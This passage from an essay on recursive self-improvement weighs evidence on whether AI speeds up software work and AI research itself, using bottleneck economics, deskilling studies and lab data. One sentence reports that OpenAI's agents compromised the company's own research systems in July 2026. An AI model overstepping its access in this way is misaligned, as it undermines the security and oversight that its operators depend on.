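| Both of these and agents that work alone | 180% |

With all three kinds of tool, the number of releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but people did not spend more of their attention on them in total. Many of the additional apps had hardly any users.

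Demirer and colleagues blame the human stages that follow the writing, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. At this elasticity, if AI-written code and human reviewing count equally and the amount of reviewing stays the same, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. Amdahl's rule would allow output to double, because it assumes that people can spend the time they save on the slow part.

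Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck with different data. After firms in their sample of 718 adopted AI agents, programmers submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed correcting. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on software written largely by AI, cites data on 22,000 programmers in which bugs and reviewing time grew several times faster than individual output. Both economic studies use data only up to early 2026, and better models may write code that needs less checking.

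In Burtsev's formula, losses like these lower χ, the share of a gain that survives to help with the next one. If commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, about a sixth of the gain survived, and only some of the releases were tools for programmers. The rise from 40% to 180% also came from better models, which a handful of AI companies built. Most of the programmers in the sample had no part in building them, so each new model was a one-time gain from outside for those programmers.

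A smaller loop runs inside ordinary teams. Some Microsoft engineers said they used the agents to make tools for their colleagues, much as Engelbart's staff did. Nobody seems to have measured whether those tools made the next ones quicker to build.

### Teams of people and AI

In chess, the human partner stopped helping once the engines became strong enough, and experiments on other kinds of work show something similar. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of them from before the current generation of AI. On average, human-AI teams did worse than whichever member did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, an average team would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better member's solo results.

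The outcome depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment, people and an AI sorted photographs of birds. The people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, they tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who were better than the AI apparently also knew better when to overrule it. Teams tended to do worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, such as diagnoses and forecasts. They did better when the task was to create something, although far fewer experiments had tested that.

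In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The update covered 420 papers, and AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than their better member working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Stronger AI has therefore not, on average, raised teams above their better member. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers caution that this may reflect other differences between experiments.

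Many of these experiments use short tasks that AI can complete alone, whereas programmers also decide what to build and deal with colleagues and users. When AI does a task better alone than with a person, an employer has a reason to automate the task instead of augmenting the person.

### What the tool leaves behind

David Krakauer, a complexity scientist who heads the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes tools that leave people more capable from tools that replace a capability. He calls the first kind complementary. His main example is the abacus, because practiced users can calculate on an imagined one. Maps are similar, because people who study them remember the layout of a place. He calls the second kind competitive. Drivers who always follow satellite navigation are no better at finding their way when it fails, and may be worse. Socrates in effect accused writing of being a competitive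 tool.

The distinction between complementary and competitive tools matters for a feedback loop because a complementary tool improves both the machine and the person, while a competitive one improves the machine but may weaken the skills of the person, who does whatever the machine cannot.

The clearest sign that relying on AI can weaken people's own skills comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that might become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland carried out without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so the seasons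 or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% with AI, and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjusting for differences between patients, the last result was no better than the first. The six experienced doctors did about equally well throughout. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last stage, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss.

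The two results conflict on whether doctors lose skill, but neither shows that they gained any. Most experiments with learners do not show gains either. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey AI help with mathematics practice. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in a later examination without it. A second version, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did about as well in the examination as students without AI.

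Novice programmers have done somewhat better. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), 69 children and teenagers learned to program, some of them with an AI that wrote code on request. Those with the AI got further in the lessons and made fewer mistakes. On tests without it, including one a week later, they did as well as the others. But *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) summarises a review of 58 studies of AI in programming education, in about two thirds of which learners relied on AI too much and learned only superficially. Lessons in which students must also change code by hand probably differ from unsupervised use.

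How people use a tool seems to matter at least as much as which tool they use. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse afterwards. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice site that does not prevent AI use. A programmer who has used AI to practise more and one who has used it to avoid practising can submit equally good programs there. Contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person appear to admit only the first.

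Professional Go players improved when they studied with programs, perhaps because they have to play their games without them and so must keep the skill.

### Adding the gain and the loss

Suppose a programmer spends half of their working time writing and testing code with an AI tool, and the other half on unaided work, such as deciding what to build. Each new version of the tool makes the aided work 20% faster. After ten versions, the aided work takes about 0.08 of the original total time and the unaided work still takes 0.5, so the programmer works 1/0.58, or about 1.7, times as fast as at the start. The table shows what happens if each version also changes the speed of the unaided work. All the rates are invented.

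| Change in unaided speed with each version | Speed after 5 versions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% faster (complementary tool) | 1.58 | 2.21 | 3.45 |
| No change | 1.43 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| 3% slower (competitive tool) | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.07 |

If unaided skill stays the same, Amdahl's rule means the programmer can never be more than twice as fast. If it improves by even 3% with each version, speed can grow without limit. If it falls by 3% with each version, overall speed peaks at about 1.33 after eight versions and then declines, even though the tool keeps getting 20% better. From the 23rd version on, the programmer is slower than before using the tool. Programmers who use these tools to build the next version would also pass their slowdown on to it, which this calculation leaves out.

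Assuming a steady loss is pessimistic, because people may lose some skill early and then stop losing it. The number of growths the Polish doctors found fell by about 21% in relative terms. A single loss of that size in unaided speed would lower the ceiling in the example from 2 to about 1.6, and the tool would still be worth having. The Norwegian result would leave the ceiling at 2. If AI later took over the unaided half too, its users' skill would no longer determine how fast the work gets done, but they would be less able to tell whether the AI was doing that half properly.

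Companies would find it hard to notice a slow loss of skill. A better tool raises output within weeks, but it takes years to find out whether junior staff have become good senior staff. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data companies collect on AI use show people applying skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether newcomers are learning them. Controlled experiments can test for learning, but so far they have covered only small groups. Evidence of a loss could therefore arrive several versions of the tool after the gains that caused it.

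## AI systems used in AI research

Most programmers who use AI assistants don't help build the next version. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do, much as Engelbart's staff both used and built NLS. No other human-machine system lets people use a better tool so directly to improve the tool itself. Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about an AI system that designs its own successor without people, but each improvement can lead to a larger one even while people still do part of the work.

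### One cycle of building a model

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it processes a huge amount of text and adjusts itself to predict each next fragment. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Before the large training run, researchers spend months coding new ideas and testing them on smaller models, and they include the changes that work. The staff then test the finished model and start using it in the next round of research.

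The ideas in AI research still come mostly from people. OpenAI asked its researchers who had supplied the central ideas behind two recent models. Those who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, one researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Anthropic has compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025.

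Writing code has changed the most. By Anthropic's count, each engineer's accepted lines of code per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the spring of 2026. In an investor video transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown says that adapting the company's software to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers months of work. In 2026 a Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help.

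AI agents cannot produce the computing power that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest to experiments. In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research systems, and in August it restricted work on Astra to more secure machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that over the following week, reinforcement learning computing for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the computing this freed. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for scarce chips.

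The large training run comes next and takes three or four months, by outside estimates. Agents are good at watching it for faults, but they can shorten it only by making the computation more efficient. Once it ends, agents help analyse the results. People still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* adds that people also validate results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

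OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished tasks of various kinds without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives these rates among others:

| Task | Finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

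Much faster coding can shorten a development cycle only slightly when other stages take most of the time. Suppose a hypothetical model takes two weeks of planning, four of coding, eight of experiments, twelve of training and four of evaluation, one after another. If agents make coding ten times as fast and evaluation twice as fast, the cycle falls from 30 weeks to 24.4. Real laboratories overlap these stages and use the saved time to test more ideas, so each cycle may produce a bigger improvement even if it takes nearly as long.

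### AlphaEvolve

One turn of the loop is easiest to trace in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. It uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that AlphaEvolve is used in training the models it runs on. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most of a model's training. This made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

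By Amdahl's rule, if speeding up a routine by 23% cut total training time by 1%, the routine took only about a twentieth of that time. Making it infinitely fast would have saved about 5%. If every experiment gained as much as the final run, Google's researchers would have about 1% more computing for the next discovery. AlphaEvolve also cut the engineering time for such routines from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments, which is a much larger gain but on a small part of the research. Gemini did improve the training of Gemini, but this round of improvement helped the next one very little. Many such savings can add up, as Brown told investors. A saving that lets 25 chips do the work of 100 multiplies with earlier savings, and Anthropic expects its models to find more of them on their own.

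### More work from each researcher

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May.

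OpenAI measured its own product to get these numbers, using an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded. It warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to delegate the kinds that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents did not improve. In OpenAI's earlier report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Ramez Naam, whose essay on Intel treated the company as a self-improving superintelligence, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in real laboratories because they use tidy tasks with clear answers. He finds that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied.

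What researchers would give up to keep their AI agents is a more useful measure than what the agents produce. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep theirs, and the median answer was up to 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. This is far below the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls the same month. Both figures are based on opinions, and METR's trial with programmers found that such opinions can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders.

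A large rise in output can bring a much smaller rise in progress. By the spring, code per engineer at Anthropic had risen eightfold, while staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in code implies a true gain of more than twofold. In July, METR urged great caution about the self-reports and said that code production was hard to translate into research productivity. To tell whether research has sped up, one has to look at the models.

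### Faster progress at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, with great uncertainty, and put the overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3.

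This is the best evidence that AI has sped up AI research, because outsiders produced it and it concerns results. Many people found it surprising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier, citing mainly an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

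Readers have to take much of this on trust, though, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says it removed most of the evidence behind the main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him accepting that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

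The index is a weaker guide than it looks because it favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, which reinforcement learning also favours. METR also thinks the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. An anonymous forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fitted a single jump, when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. The jump would be a one-time gain, and the faster growth afterwards could come from better methods that people devised.

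A single new training method can nearly double the measured pace of AI progress without any feedback from the models. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, when models could do little research. The change came at about the time companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Of the four measures Epoch AI compared, one, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

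OpenAI's version of the index shows a smaller change than Anthropic's. iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site, reports a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. The first rate is about a sixth higher, but the two figures cover different periods and come from different testers.

### A sharp bend at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI also published figures based on perplexity, a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next fragment of a text it has not seen, and a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration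 in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast.

A footnote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed to the design of the newest models. A forum user, gw (2026), offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it solved the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research at once.

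The slopes are compatible with this. The fall since 2022 averages a little over 0.04 a year, so steady progress that reached the models late could have produced both lines. If gw is right, the fast stretch should end when OpenAI has used up its backlog, and two or three more large models would be a fair test of that.

Some of the bend may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artifact, though he doubts Ord is right. He also reports a separate concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss also misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own curve. OpenAI's pretraining barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved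 enormously at reasoning.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

Suppose agents could soon do everything a human researcher does. A laboratory could then run a huge number of them, but would still have the same chips for experiments. Economists describe the result with a constant-elasticity production function. If L is research labour, from people or agents, and C is computing for experiments, then research effort E is

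E = (½ × L^q + ½ × C^q)^(1/q)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − q), measures how easily one input can replace the other. For simplicity, this example weights labour and chips equally. If the elasticity is 2, q is one half, and ten times the labour with the same chips gives (½ × 3.16 + ½)², or 4.3 times the effort. If the elasticity is one half, q is −1, and the same increase in labour gives 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8 times the effort.

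| Research labour | Effort, easy substitution (elasticity 2) | Effort, in between (1) | Effort, hard substitution (½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.82 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 2.00 times |

When extra researchers cannot easily make up for a limited number of experiments, a thousand times as many researchers cannot do much better than ten times as many, because everyone is waiting for results. If that describes AI research, a feedback loop running through software alone would soon stall.

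Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing and researchers can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing got cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, so if the laboratories responded by buying much more computing per researcher, the two inputs must be easy to substitute. Counting all research computing, they got an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which means substitution is easy. When they instead counted how many experiments at the scale of the best current models the computing could run, the elasticity was near zero, which means substitution is almost impossible. Large experiments had not become cheap because the leading models had grown so fast.

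The answer depends on whether research needs full-size experiments. Data from four companies over eleven years cannot settle that, and Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Whitfill has also explained that the model assumes AI that can fully replace a researcher. Until such AI exists, human judgement is another scarce input, and the laboratory could face two bottlenecks.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who thinks a software-driven explosion is plausible, expects AI researchers to get around a shortage of chips. They could run smaller experiments, choose them better and stop the hopeless ones early. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. The evidence on small experiments is discouraging, however, because many algorithmic advances apparently help only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computing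 needed for pretraining by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until a laboratory has enough computing power to use it.

They also caution against reading too much into this. Companies were buying more chips every year, so researchers had a strong incentive to look for algorithms that suit large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found different algorithms. In OpenAI's survey, staff would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips, which is mild evidence that computing power is the scarcer input. But the survey covered only small changes, and the dispute is about the effect of a hundredfold increase in labour.

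### Returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked how many times the efficiency of software would double each time the total research done so far doubled, if AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed. This figure is the return to software research. More efficient software allows more AI researchers to run on the same chips, so progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

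A modest difference in the estimated return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles, can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If the return is 1.2, a laboratory has to multiply its total research to date by 1.78 to double efficiency again. Because the previous doubling gave it twice as many AI researchers, this one takes 11% less time, and after six doublings the pace has itself doubled. If the return is 0.8, total research has to grow 2.38-fold, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and after four the pace has halved.

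Eth and Davidson concluded from the history of several kinds of software that feedback from automated research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Estimates of the return to software research, meaning the growth in performance divided by the growth in research, vary a good deal. In a companion paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chip making had a higher return of about 5, based on figures from Bloom and colleagues in which transistor counts grew by 35% a year while research grew by about 7%. But better chips did not multiply the number of chip designers, whereas better software would let a laboratory run more AI researchers. The software estimates may be too high because the researchers also had a growing supply of chips. Some of the progress attributed to more thinking may have come from more experiments,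 and would not continue if the number of chips stayed fixed.

Two other objections concern what AI agents could discover. The first is that they may find only easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot picking apples, and report a common opinion that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. By April 2026, agents had been credited with four recent records in a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. METR treats this as weak evidence that agents can make new discoveries, because they may have seen the relevant ideas in their training data. The second objection is that agents might improve quickly at tasks that a computer can score, such as optimising code, and hardly at all at harder ones. In that case, Cunningham and colleagues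 expect a narrow acceleration that does little for the rest of the economy.

### Where the threshold lies

Cunningham and colleagues turned their general condition into one that data can at least partly fill in. Progress in AI accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

The first factor is the same kind of return that Eth and Davidson estimated, and the product corresponds to Burtsev's reproduction number. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research staff and computing for experiments also roughly tripled. For the third factor they used the Epoch index, on which a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, or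 roughly 15% more effort per point.

Nobody has measured the extra effort directly, so this estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Anthropic's staff put their gain from AI at fourfold, up from almost nothing earlier. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product 0.56, well below the threshold for self-reinforcing growth. Research effort would have had to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points to reach that threshold.

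The estimate is generous in one way, since people overrate their gains and a researcher's labour is only part of research. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. It is stingy in another way. Another estimate in the same paper has algorithms improving tenfold a year rather than threefold, once one counts reinforcement learning and everything else besides pretraining. If research effort still tripled, the return is about 2.1. The product comes out like this:

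| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Return to research of 1 | Return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

One of the four combinations is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough. They expect the gain per point to increase, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a METR note on the paper, two of them say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, and that the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

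### What the speed-up implies

A reproduction number below 1 can still double the pace of progress. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, growth in staff and chips raises capability, and better AI raises it further. By the same calculation as for the compiler, a reproduction number of 0.5 turns each unit of progress from added staff and chips into two units in total. So a laboratory can progress twice as fast as it would without AI's help while its budget keeps growing, and slow down when that growth stops.

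METR's central estimate for Anthropic is such a doubling. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, which implies a loop of about 0.44. If AI caused the whole speed-up, the range from 1.3 to 3 implies a loop between 0.23 and 0.67. All of these are below 1 and not far from the estimate of 0.56, which came from different data. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new pace. If the loop had recently crossed 1, progress could also have doubled while still accelerating, so these figures cannot rule out a loop above 1.

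The difficulty term in Burtsev's ratio, σ, rests on estimates of algorithmic progress made mostly before 2025. Laboratories have newer figures for their own progress but have not published them. The only evidence for χ, the share of a gain that survives, is the gap between output and progress. Code output has grown eightfold while the pace of progress has about doubled, and part of that gap is code that nobody needed. The delay τ is the best known of the terms, at three to six months between large models. With a delay of five months and a reproduction number of 1.2, an extra gain would take at least about 19 months to double.

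The potential gain, *a*, has the least data, but METR's pilot study of a fixed research task allows a crude check. People using Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 index points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's graph. At that rate the two models would be about ten points apart, so each point would correspond to a speedup of about 6%. That is less than half of the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues require. The estimate also comes from a single task, and the effect on a whole laboratory would be smaller because of time spent waiting for experiments.

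Rising spending explains part of what looks like feedback. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. At list prices of $2,400 a day, the median researcher's agents would cost about $600,000 over a working year. Some of the extra progress must come from buying more machine labour, just as the chip industry kept Moore's law going by hiring. METR found that training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, but this does not rule out an effect from spending on agents, which run on different computing from a training run.

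That spending is part of the feedback loop only when revenue from AI pays for it. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this strengthens the feedback. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still finance most of their spending. If the strength of the feedback is below 1, the loop can amplify the effect of investors' money but cannot replace it.

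## Whether gains from computers differ in kind from gains from writing and institutions

All seven cases had a feedback loop somewhere, but the loops improved different things and ran into different limits.

| Case | What improved | Who or what improved it | Length of a cycle | What stayed fixed | Did growth speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and printing | Keeping and copying records | Craftsmen, many from other trades | Centuries | The brain, and the slow spread of inventions | No clear sign of it |
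| Institutions and group knowledge | How many people share ideas, and how well | A population that better technology helped to feed | A human generation | The brain, and the years it takes to raise and train a person | Probably, until the 1960s |
| Engelbart's laboratory | Software for writing software | The staff who used it | Days inside, about thirty years outside | Unaided thinking, and supplies from outside | Nobody measured it |
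| Chip design | Transistors on a chip | Engineers using earlier chips, in growing numbers | About two years | Factory time and physical experiments | No, it held steady |
| Chess and Go | The programs' strength of play | Engineers, and programs playing themselves | Hours to years | The rules, and the limit of perfect play | Better players did not produce better programs |
| Programmers with AI assistants | Code written per person | Mostly a few AI companies | Months | Time for reviewing and releasing code | Code did, finished software much less |
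| AI research | The capability of the models | Researchers using earlier models and more chips | Three to six months | Chips for experiments, and people's choice of ideas | Yes, about twofold at Anthropic |

Growth probably sped up in two of the seven cases, and in both the feedback loop added workers. Better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, and AI companies now run more and better agents. Chip makers also added engineers, but they had to recruit and train each one, and growth only held steady. Two cases are few, and people dispute the evidence for both, but they suggest considering how a loop changes the number of workers as well as how much a tool helps each one.

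### Civilisation as the self-improver

Several writers think computers merely continue a process that began long ago. Tim Tyler goes furthest in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, an undated essay. He argues that Good was wrong to think an intelligence explosion requires a machine cleverer than any person. In Tyler's view, it requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and people and their machines together already form one. Some object that the explosion cannot have started because people are no cleverer than they were, but Tyler replies that networks of people and machines now do the designing, and that both the machines and the networks keep improving.

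Tyler traces the intelligence explosion back to the first brains. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years over the past 550 million, while robot controllers double in processing power every year or two. On those figures, doubling has become about ten million times as fast. A continuous process can speed up that much, so computers may have very different effects from earlier advances even if they continue the same trend.

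François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, drew a calmer conclusion from a similar picture in 2017. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, quotes most of his essay. Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and the internet, and that civilisation has been improving these for a very long time. He described such loops as common, since better robots manufacture better robots and a larger empire can conquer more land. In his view they never explode, because some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck or rivals push back. He thought science was the nearest observable thing to a self-improving AI, and judged that physics had advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.

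The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached much the same view in a 2021 essay for the *New Yorker*. He argued that people born ten thousand years ago could learn as well as we can, but that we have inherited thinking tools such as Arabic numerals, which let a child do long division. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, accepts his main thesis that recursive self-improvement happens to civilisation as a whole and not to individuals. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes Chiang as finding the idea of a program that designs ever better versions of itself "less plausible" the more he examined its assumptions.

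Chollet and Chiang wrote about AI in general, while *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the large models behind today's chatbots. It puts them in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what thousands of producers know into one number, which a buyer can use without understanding how anyone made the goods. A language model compresses an enormous body of text, also losing information, and lets people rearrange what the text contains. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore drawing indirectly on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four co-authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

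In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi say that the "singularity", Vinge's word for the moment when runaway AI transforms human life, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Besides steam engines, that period produced government statistics, large firms and mass markets, which let millions of strangers coordinate by simplifying a world too complicated for anyone to grasp. Macaques do something similar on a smaller scale. They signal submission to one another, so each can predict who would win a fight without remembering every past one.

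This comparison is useful for thinking about how AI will affect jobs, politics and culture, which is mostly what Farrell and Shalizi care about. The claim that language models are a form of retrieval now looks weaker. Farrell and colleagues expected the models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new. A year later, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, listed a new proof that AI had constructed about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might be more like agents, and treated them as a separate question.

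Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think that every earlier explosion of intelligence was social, creating a larger thinking unit rather than better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what others had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member's life. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, working in a system more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and say that in this sense it has already begun.

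That history is compatible with very fast growth. Kremer's loop between population and technology was entirely social, and by his figures its reproduction number was near 3. If AI agents are new members of the group that produces ideas, the social view gives a reason to expect acceleration, though people often use it to argue for calm.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

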